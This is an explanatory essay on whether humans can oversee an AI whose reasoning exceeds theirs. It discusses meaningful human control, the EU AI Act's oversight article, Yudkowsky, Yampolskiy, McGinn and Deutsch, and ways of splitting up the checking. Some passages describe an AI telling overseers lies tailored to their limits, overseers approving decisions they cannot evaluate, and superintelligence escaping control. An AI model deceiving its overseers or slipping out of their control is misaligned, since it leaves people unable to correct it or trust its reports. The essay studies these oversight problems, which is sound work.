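# The capability-gap argument: can humans oversee an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow?

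## What does it mean to oversee an AI by understanding its decisions?

Human oversight means putting people in a position to watch an AI system and correct it when it goes wrong. Ethics guidelines for AI routinely call for it, and the European Union has written it into law. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically one with the authority to influence what the system does or what effects it has. The natural way to do this is to check whether the system's proposals make sense before approving or rejecting them. According to the capability-gap argument, nobody will be able to make that check once an AI reasons better than any human.

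An *overseer* is a person or group responsible for judging an AI's decisions, with the power to stop or change them. Judging a decision *on the merits* means weighing the reasons for and against it rather than trusting its source. For example, a patient judges an operation on the merits if they read the surgical trials and conclude that it is worth the risk, but not if they agree to it because the surgeon has a fine reputation. The patient who relies on reputation may well choose more wisely. In *comprehension-based oversight*, the overseer approves a decision because they understand why it is right.

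Authors define "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for policy-level governance or review after the fact. The distinction is useful, but, as they complain, laws and much of the literature conflate the two. An overseer as defined above does some of each.

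### Reasoning, output and consequences

Suppose a national electricity grid operator asks an AI to draw up next year's maintenance schedule. The operator has to take thousands of lines, transformers and generators out of service at some point, and each outage puts more load on the rest of the network. The AI assigns each outage a date, and an engineer must sign the schedule or send it back.

The engineer could test the AI's *output*, the calendar, against written constraints. No repair crew may be in two places on one day, no substation may lose both its supply lines at once, and enough generating capacity must remain each week to cover the forecast peak. An ordinary computer program could run that test, and she would not need to know why the AI picked March.

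She could also sign the schedule and judge it by its *consequences*, counting the blackouts that follow. This is informative, but the evidence comes late, and a year with few blackouts may be due more to a mild winter than to a good schedule.

Or she could try to follow the AI's *reasoning*. Perhaps it inferred from temperature readings that the transformer would not survive another summer, and weighed this against a power station's return to service in April. If she traces those considerations, finds them sound and signs for that reason, she has practised comprehension-based oversight, the only one of the three methods that requires her to follow the reasoning.

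The three assessments can disagree. A schedule may satisfy every written constraint and still be bad because the constraints left something out, and a badly reasoned schedule may do no harm. Software is a real case in which people can check an output without understanding its effects. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers can test code changes written by a language model, or sometimes obtain a formal guarantee about them. Yet they think real-time human oversight of such changes is not meaningful in complex systems, since even the people developing the software often do not understand what a change will affect. They also observe that reviewing consequences after the fact works well where someone can easily undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. It works less well for a blackout, which nobody can reverse. They argue that every method requires the ability to detect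 failures, and they value the overseer's understanding largely because it supplies that ability.

### Meaningful human control

The most influential philosophical account of what people must understand about an autonomous machine came out of the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. The principle is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. The phrase had no agreed meaning, which may have helped the principle win wide support.

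Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that an operator can be "in the loop" without having meaningful control. For example, an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on controls nothing of moral importance. They argue that even an operator with real causal influence lacks meaningful control after misjudging what the system can do.

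Their positive account draws on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The first requirement isn't met when someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs help and recognises the reason to go out, but can't, and the second isn't met when someone has been brainwashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to systems of people and machines instead of individual minds, as two necessary conditions called *tracking* and *tracing*.

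A system satisfies tracking if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that fails at tracking. It was good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. In the grid example, tracking would mean, among many other things, that if a new hospital came to depend on a certain line, the AI would move that line's outage or arrange a backup.

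Tracing concerns the people involved. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible for the crash, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. By analogy, an autonomous system's behaviour must trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use who meets two requirements. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person meets both requirements.

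Tracing is therefore the condition that requires human understanding. Tracking concerns how the system behaves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want that behaviour to be verifiable, but repeated testing might verify it without anyone following the system's reasoning.

Tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, but not the grounds of each decision. In the case of weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject some critics' view that control always requires a human operator to make a decision close in time to each attack. They doubt, though, that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to control them from further away. They cite a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of things a general would have to consider before deployment, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular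 battlespace, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Nothing on the list requires the general to work out why the weapon chose a given target. Similarly, an engineer who knew where the grid scheduler performs well and where it fails, and who knew that she would answer for a blackout, might satisfy tracing without being able to explain what the scheduler did in March.

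The understanding has to be technical as well as moral. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate the condition and give the example of someone who supervises an automated car without understanding traffic rules, and who would therefore not meet it. Liu and Xu set a stronger condition, writing that humans must understand how an AI system makes decisions. Their version is much closer to comprehension-based oversight, and a wide capability gap would threaten it sooner. Whether humans could meet even the weaker condition with a superhuman AI is a separate, harder question.

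### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues begin from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be chiefly the reduction of risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only the appearance of an option.
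- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are, what interventions are available and what each would bring about.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone whose job of watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that their mind cannot help wandering does not meet this condition.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly. A racist overseeing a university admissions system might have everything else on the list and use it to push down applicants of colour.

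They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each element a given setting requires.

A capability gap bears most directly on epistemic access. The overseer may not know when to press the stop button, even though the gap doesn't affect their motives or their power to press it. Sterz and colleagues say the overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, provided they know enough to achieve their aims. How much is enough depends on the task. To halt a factory robot that is about to strike a worker, the overseer only needs to see the arm swinging. To improve on a maintenance schedule by sending it back, an engineer has to know, or at least have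 good grounds to suspect, that it carries more risk than some alternative she could get instead. Sterz and colleagues also report an irony that critics of oversight have noticed. Many organisations adopt an AI system because it makes better decisions than human experts, and then appoint human experts to supervise it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

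- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

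Sterz and colleagues match this list to their own conditions, using the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the clauses on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Their condition of fitting intentions has almost no counterpart in the law, because the law regulates conduct.

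Article 14 uses "understand" for the system's capacities and limitations and "interpret" for its output. A person can interpret an output correctly by knowing what it means, without knowing why it is right. The engineer interprets the calendar correctly if she reads it as a recommendation with a certain margin of error and not as a guarantee. Article 14 comes nearest to a duty to assess single decisions in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control where the law considers this disproportionate. This is still a check on the output, because two officers can compare two photographs without knowing how the software made the match.

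Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

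The grid scheduler might not be covered even then. In critical infrastructure the Act covers only "safety components", and the July amendment narrowed that term to systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives examples. It lists as high-risk an AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns on an electricity grid, but not one that forecasts demand to optimise the grid or one that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance. A maintenance scheduler looks more like the last two, so a company might have no obligation under Article 14 to have an engineer sign off its schedule.

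### What "superhuman" means

People use "superhuman" for at least three comparisons: better than the average person, better than the best expert, and better than all of humanity working together. A widely cited scale by Morris and colleagues grades AI systems by the share of people they outperform. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives its thresholds as "competent" above 50%, "expert" above 90% and "virtuoso" above 99%, with "superhuman" for a system that beats everyone. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a virtuoso must reach the 99th percentile of *skilled* adults. This refinement is sensible because hardly any adults have tried a specialized task such as grid scheduling, so outperforming 99% of all adults at it would show little skill. The labels are also hard to apply consistently. The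 first paper rates AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as superhuman at that one game, while the second lists it as a virtuoso.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the strictest definition, reserving "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. It also notes that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to match people in every area.

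The middle comparison is the most useful for questions of oversight, so "superhuman" without further qualification will mean better at a task than the best human experts. An AI that only beats the average person poses no special difficulty, because a grid company can hire an expert to oversee it. Oversight becomes difficult before an AI can beat all of humanity together. The middle sense also allows that a team with enough time might be able to assess what no single member could, which the strongest sense rules out.

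The *capability gap* is the amount by which an AI's competence at a task exceeds the overseer's. It depends on who the overseer is. A junior engineer on a night shift, with forty minutes to approve a revised schedule, may face a wide gap even with an AI that is not superhuman.

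## What does the argument claim, step by step?

Written out in full, the capability-gap argument runs as follows:

1. To judge a decision on its merits, a person must be competent at the reasoning behind it.
2. A superhuman AI's reasoning exceeds the competence of every human.
3. So no human can judge a superhuman AI's decisions on their merits.
4. Comprehension-based oversight requires the overseer to judge decisions on their merits.
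5. So comprehension-based oversight of a superhuman AI fails.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the rest, as long as "competence" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 follows from the definition of comprehension-based oversight.

Premise 2 is only partly a matter of definition. A superhuman AI outperforms people by definition, but whether anyone has built one for a particular task, and how it outperforms people, are empirical questions. A chess program might beat every grandmaster by using ideas that no grandmaster understands. Or it might win by searching without error through millions of positions, each simple enough for a club player to assess. This second program would still be superhuman, even though people could understand each step of its reasoning.

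Whether Premise 1 is true depends on what kind of competence it refers to, even though it sounds true by definition.

The failure in step 5 can happen even while people keep approving decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately. The grid engineer could keep signing maintenance schedules for years after she stopped understanding them.

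Step 5 does not amount to a loss of all control either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension and control as separate human abilities. It describes control as the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension has failed, for example by pulling the plug. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a stricter definition in *Control Inversion* (2025). For him, meaningful human control requires that people can comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. On that definition, people who cannot comprehend the system lack meaningful control of it, even if the off switch works.

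### Plans that people could not have thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a well-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues in item 28 that the AI will be smarter than people in whatever domain they use it, so they can't mentally check all the possibilities it examines or foresee all its options. In item 29, he argues that the AI's outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

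In item 30, Yudkowsky applies this to a "pivotal act", his term for an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He isn't proposing this, and he says it slightly overestimates the power required. If people already knew how to carry out such an act, they wouldn't need the AI. So the AI's plan will depend on facts they don't know, and they won't be able to work out all its results. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to be pivotal and safe to use after human checking. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this within weeks.

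Item 29 has less to do with the capability gap than it seems. Nobody can predict all of a new drug's side effects from its chemical formula, whether a superhuman AI or a second-rate chemist designed it. Item 30 also sets a very strict standard by requiring people to fully understand all the effects of a plan before it runs. Yudkowsky admits that nobody could guarantee this even with an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. No company board has ever met that standard in overseeing its chief executive. Yudkowsky's reason for being strict is that a single mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody alive to correct it. But then much of the argument depends on the stakes, and an engineer who can reverse a bad decision next week may need to understand much less.

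In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a more extreme possibility, that a superintelligent AI would have options for which humans lack even the concepts. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer writes fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they end up breeding anteaters on vast farms and releasing them beside the ants to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

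In another memoir the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal because the ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies collapse. This rule is close to comprehension-based oversight. It prevents anteater farms, as the ants wanted, but it also denies them the treatment that would have saved them. An overseer who refuses everything she doesn't understand may also block help she needs.

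The gap in the analogy is very wide. Nobody can teach ants about infectious disease, whereas humans discovered it and now teach it to schoolchildren. Conitzer suggests that many people who work on aligning AI may be imagining a system less far above us than we are above ants. The chapter is also mainly about how to give such a system sensible instructions, which is a different problem from judging a proposal it has already made.

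Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, has an example with people on both sides of the capability gap. The example, in the article *Cognitive uncontainability*, is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might well understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a clever solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. But the example specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains it, and anyone standing in front of a working one could feel that the air was cold.

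### Four kinds of competence

"Competent at the reasoning" could mean at least four things. A person may be able to *produce* a decision, *follow* the reasons for it when someone explains them, *check* whether it is correct, or *recognise* success on seeing it. In chess, a person can have some of these abilities without the others. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that no legal move can save it. Suppose a beginner who knows only the rules is watching a superhuman program.

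The first case is a move that gives checkmate at once. The beginner might never have found it and might be unable to explain the play that led up to it. But they can see on the board that the king is under attack and check that every possible escape fails. No other move could be better, so they have judged the move completely on its merits, without trusting the program.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives a longer example in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. A chess program gives up its queen, the most powerful piece, and explains why by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. The opponent gets eleven replies before checkmate. If only one reply is legal each time, the beginner has one line of play to check. With two legal replies each time there are $2^{11}$, or 2,048, lines, and with three there are $3^{11}$, or 177,147,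 which would take about 3,000 hours at a minute per line. Each step requires only the rules, so the beginner can finish without the kind of understanding a chess teacher could give of why the sacrifice works.

Now suppose that the program gives up its queen for a slight advantage in position that it predicts will help it forty moves later. The beginner has no forced checkmate to go through and might not understand an explanation without years of study. They will recognise a win if one comes, but a single win proves little, because the opponent may have blundered.

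| | Checkmate in one | Forced checkmate in twelve | Sacrifice for a long-term advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce | Perhaps not | No | No |
| Follow | Yes | Partly, with a good teacher | Probably not |
| Check | Yes | Yes, given enough time | No |
| Recognise success | Yes | Yes, at the end | Only at the end, and one game proves little |

These cases show that the argument uses "competent" ambiguously. If it means able to produce the decision, premise 2 is close to true by definition, because a superhuman AI produces better decisions than people do, but premise 1 is false, as the beginner shows. If it means having whatever ability is needed to judge the decision, premise 1 is trivially true, but premise 2 no longer follows from the fact that the AI is superhuman. Someone would have to show, for the task in question, that people can neither follow the AI's reasons nor check its answers.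 The argument depends on that empirical claim, but much of its plausibility comes from the uncontroversial claim that people can't produce decisions as good as the AI's.

A good reply in defence of premise 1 is that judging a decision often means comparing it with alternatives, which somebody has to think of. The grid engineer might follow every reason the AI gives for taking a line out of service in March, find each one sound, and still miss that April would be safer. Checkmate is unusual because no better move can exist. For most practical decisions, an overseer needs enough production competence to come up with a rival plan or an objection that nobody has mentioned, though not as much competence as the AI has. She could ask the AI for a list of alternatives, but would then have to trust the list. The need to think of alternatives is the most convincing part of Yudkowsky's item 28.

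Yampolskiy agrees that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but thinks both could be beyond the smartest human. He predicts a barrier at any concept that would require an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high. This argument is weak because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, a score of 250 is also ten standard deviations above the mean, where there are no people to calibrate a test against. There may well be concepts that no human could learn, but we can't use IQ to find where they begin.

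### Predicting a move and judging it

The argument probably appeals to people partly because it resembles another principle that is much easier to defend. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. According to a passage reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know exactly how such a character would think, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

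Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making the moves they predicted. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but by definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

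A reader of the Arbital article objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its computations with pencil and paper. This is right in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person examining one per second would need over six years to reproduce one second of its play. The article's principle needs a qualification about time and tools, and the article does include the words "without machine aid".

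The proof that people can't predict a better player's moves doesn't show that they can't evaluate them. Someone who had no hope of finding a good move may still be able to tell that it is good once it is on the board, whereas predicting the move requires naming it before seeing it.

However, when there are few options, a person who can evaluate all of them perfectly can also find the best one. A chess position typically offers a few dozen legal moves, so a person who could rate every move as accurately as Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by choosing the highest-rated one. A weaker player therefore can't rate every move that accurately. A beginner can only recognise some good moves and check some claims about others. When there are too many options to try, even perfect evaluation doesn't enable a person to find the best one. Anybody can tell whether a lock is open, but a lock with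 a twelve-digit code has a trillion settings, and trying them all at one a second would take more than 31,000 years.

People can also predict where a more capable agent's decisions will lead without predicting the decisions. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport without knowing which way it will turn at any junction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this combination of confidence about outcomes and uncertainty about actions, and it rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

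The visitor is confident because they know that the friend wants to get there and knows the way. This is trust in the source rather than comprehension-based oversight. Deep Blue's programmers were in a similar position. Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection* that they examined how the program searched through possible games, concluded that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively toward that goal, and ran it without knowing what it would play. They evaluated the design but not the moves. When an AI's aims are in doubt, an overseer would first have to establish that it has the intended goal and knows how to reach it, which the visitor takes for granted about the friend.

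### From "some" to "none"

Step 3 covers all of a superhuman AI's decisions, but the theoretical results offered in its support cover only some of them. Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining "certain decisions" in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The same paper defines incomprehensibility as the inability of any human to completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. It exempts simple systems that play games such as tic-tac-toe, and describes a spectrum from completely explainable to completely unexplainable AI.

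One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses counting. A string of binary digits can encode any decision together with the data and the model behind it. There are $2^N$ strings of length $N$ but only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, so no method can give every string of length $N$ its own shorter code. At least one string therefore cannot be compressed, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no complete explanation simpler than the full model.

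The same counting supports the stronger claim that fewer than one string in 500 can be compressed by ten or more digits. But these are arbitrary strings, and a model that has learned something from data is not arbitrary. A person can also judge a decision without reproducing the whole model. The beginner who checked the forced checkmate needed only the moves and could ignore the millions of positions that the program searched and rejected.

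Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so by this analogy some decisions would have no explanation. But an AI confined to the same system could not prove those statements either, so the analogy doesn't show a gap between the AI and its overseers, even if it shows a limit on explanation.

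*On Controllability of AI* (2020), also by Yampolskiy, concludes that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. The paper draws on other considerations too, but the results about comprehension can't support such a general conclusion, because they show only that some decisions are beyond people, not how many or which ones. In most games, even a superhuman chess program makes some moves that a beginner could approve, such as capturing an undefended queen. The LessWrong page *strong uncontainability* makes the point more generally: an agent might find winning strategies that humans can't recognize in some domains, but not in all, since tic-tac-toe has no such strategies.

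A defender of the argument can concede that people can judge some of an AI's decisions and still worry that the ones they can't judge may matter most. Yudkowsky's item 30 has this form, since it concerns only pivotal acts and would be unaffected if people could check everything else. Similarly, an overseer may be able to assess ninety-nine steps of a long plan but not the one that determines whether it succeeds. These concerns are reasonable, but they need evidence about which decisions people can judge. The overseer could also approve what she understands and refuse the rest, an option that step 3 ignores, though she would lose out as Conitzer's ants did.

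### An honest and patient AI

Human oversight can fail for reasons unrelated to how well the AI reasons. An overseer who must approve ten thousand decisions in one morning will fail even if each decision is simple. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents may work at superhuman speed and scale, with several interacting at once, and treats people's limited understanding of how agents reason as a further obstacle.

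Deception is another reason. Yampolskiy warns that advanced AI could tell its users highly believable lies tailored to each listener's limits. This is a serious danger, but an AI no cleverer than its overseer could lie too.

A thought experiment can isolate the capability gap, using an AI that makes one decision a year, answers every question truthfully, points out the weaknesses in its own proposals, and waits as long as the overseer likes. Such an AI poses no problems of speed, volume or deception. If oversight that depends on understanding its reasoning would still fail, the cause must be the difficulty of that reasoning.

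*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) similarly distinguishes a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-level mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. The premise that a superhuman AI's reasoning exceeds human competence requires something like strong superhumanity, because an overseer could catch up with a merely faster AI by taking more time.

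Some of the published arguments pass this test better than others. Conitzer's does well because it assumes that the humans are aligned with the ants. Aguirre argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would escape meaningful control because people can't match its speed, complexity or depth of thought. The illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly growing company, so that a year of its business feels like a week. This example is mostly about speed, along with limits on how much information can reach the executive and a divergence of goals. If the AI waited for the executive to catch up, most of the difficulty would disappear, leaving only complexity and depth. There might still be pressure to stop waiting. Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that a more capable tier of government would gradually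 displace the human one as its superior performance became apparent.

Even an honest AI may be limited in what it can explain. Yampolskiy describes a neural network that decides on mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full account of those facts and all the network's weights would be of little use to anyone. An account of only the two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also contributed and might have changed the result. Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable.

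But a simplification can be good enough to judge by. If the applicant's debts are so large that no plausible combination of other facts would justify the loan, a loan officer can follow that reason, check the figures and agree with the refusal. An honest AI could also tell the officer when a decision depended on many small considerations on each side and no short summary would settle it. Comprehension-based oversight would then be difficult, unless the officer could break the decision into parts or spend long enough on it to learn what the network had learned.

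## Is the gap absolute, or does it depend on the domain and the time available?

An overseer who can't follow the reasoning behind an AI's decision may have reached an *absolute limit*, meaning no human could understand it. She may have reached a *time limit*, meaning a human could work through the reasoning but would need longer than anyone has. Or she may lack *training* that somebody else has or that she could get.

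The usual examples mix up three kinds of limit. Conitzer's ants face an absolute limit, since nobody could teach them what an anteater farm is. The beginner with 177,147 lines of chess to check is short of time. The eleventh-century householder who can't make sense of a sketch of an air conditioner needs to learn some physics. Only an absolute limit would support a claim about every human, however long they have and whatever they study. An overseer can overcome a lack of time with more hours or more helpers, and a lack of training by studying or by handing the job to someone who has studied.

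### Thoughts that no human could have

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known account of an absolute limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may understand things that a rat cannot. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, as electrons are real although no monkey can form the concept of one.

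McGinn's own example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why there is experience, and asks how humans could discover that property. Introspection reveals people's experiences but not the brain, and observing the brain through the senses doesn't reveal any experience in it. To explain what they observe there, they only ever need more physical concepts. McGinn concludes that humans cannot discover the property, although a mind built differently might find it unremarkable.

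The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that some ideas are probably beyond human understanding, however much time people have. Researchers in Kyoto have taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order, but nobody expects a chimpanzee to follow Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, however long it is taught. The human brain also evolved, and although it is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the point where humans could understand everything. Humans might then be unable to follow some of an AI's reasoning, just as chimpanzees cannot follow Euclid's proof.

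I find it hard to object to this as a claim about what is possible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular decision depends on a closed concept. A maintenance schedule for an electricity grid, however ingenious, is about transformers and weather, which humans already have concepts for.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys don't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas humans understand the questions that McGinn thinks they can't answer. This doesn't settle the matter, because a five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue and not follow the answer. But understanding the question still helps an overseer a good deal. Unlike a chimpanzee, the grid engineer knows what a blackout is and why she doesn't want one.

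### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that human understanding has an absolute limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. Part of the argument comes from the theory of computation. A computer with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and a person with pencil and paper can perform those operations. So a person could compute whatever a superintelligence computes, and the only differences are speed and memory, which people can extend with technology. Deutsch compares believing in things that humans could never explain to believing in the supernatural.

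He also answers the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that some abilities reach a point beyond which there is no higher kind. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers, but the ten digits with place value can express every whole number, so no other notation could express more of them. If human explanation is universal in this way, chimpanzees are below the threshold, humans are above it, and there is no higher level for an AI to reach.

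The weak point is the move from computing to understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person could produce fluent answers without understanding a word. Searle was arguing about computers, but the person in his example is a human who has carried out every step. Some philosophers reply that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese. That wouldn't help an overseer, who must herself understand what she is approving.

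Time is a further obstacle. Suppose a computation has $10^{15}$ steps and a person carries out one per second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the work takes

$$\frac{10^{15}}{3.15 \times 10^7} \approx 3.2 \times 10^7 \text{ years},$$

or about 32 million years without sleep. This is not a large computation. A single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform roughly that many arithmetic operations in one second. Deutsch would tell the overseer to use a computer. She would then have the result sooner, but she would have followed no more of it than before. Universality in principle doesn't give understanding in practice.

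The calculation doesn't show that understanding is impossible either, because following a conclusion rarely requires repeating every step that led to it. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to $10^{15}$ at one per second would also take 32 million years. But a schoolchild who pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on will see that every pair has the same total, and can work out the answer in a minute. The time needed depends on whether a shortcut like this exists and whether anyone finds it.

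*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory, on tiny neural networks trained to perform algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Today's leading models have many billions. An overseer needs much less than full understanding, since she can judge a chess move or a loan refusal without knowing how the network arrived at it. But the result makes it unwise to rely on understanding an AI's reasoning by examining its internal workings.

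### Does breaking the argument into parts help?

Dividing the work among many people helps with the time limit only if the steps can be done in parallel. In that case, all eight billion people alive, each taking one step per second, could finish $10^{15}$ steps in about 35 hours. If each step needs the result of the one before, they would be no faster than one person working alone.

Even if it worked, nobody in the crowd would understand the result, because each person would have done 125,000 sums without knowing what they were for. It is better to divide an argument into claims about its subject. The grid engineer might approve a schedule because winter demand stays below capacity, no town depends on a single line, and the weakest transformers get their repairs before summer. She can see why a schedule with those features would be good. Her colleagues examine each claim and split it further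 where they need to. If a person can combine ten claims at a time, six levels of splitting cover a million elementary claims without anyone having to hold more than ten in mind.

The engineer then understands the structure of the case and takes the details on trust. This is no longer oversight based purely on comprehension, but few managers of large projects have ever had anything better, and it may well be good enough.

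Someone must decide how to split the checking among helpers, and that takes some grasp of the whole. Mistakes can also fall between the parts, as when two colleagues each confirm a claim about "peak demand" but mean different hours of the day. Some judgements can barely be split. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill from their colour, posture and manner together, even if none of these would be alarming alone. Similarly, if an AI weighs thousands of weak signals at once, the helpers are left with thousands of trivial claims and no idea what they add up to.

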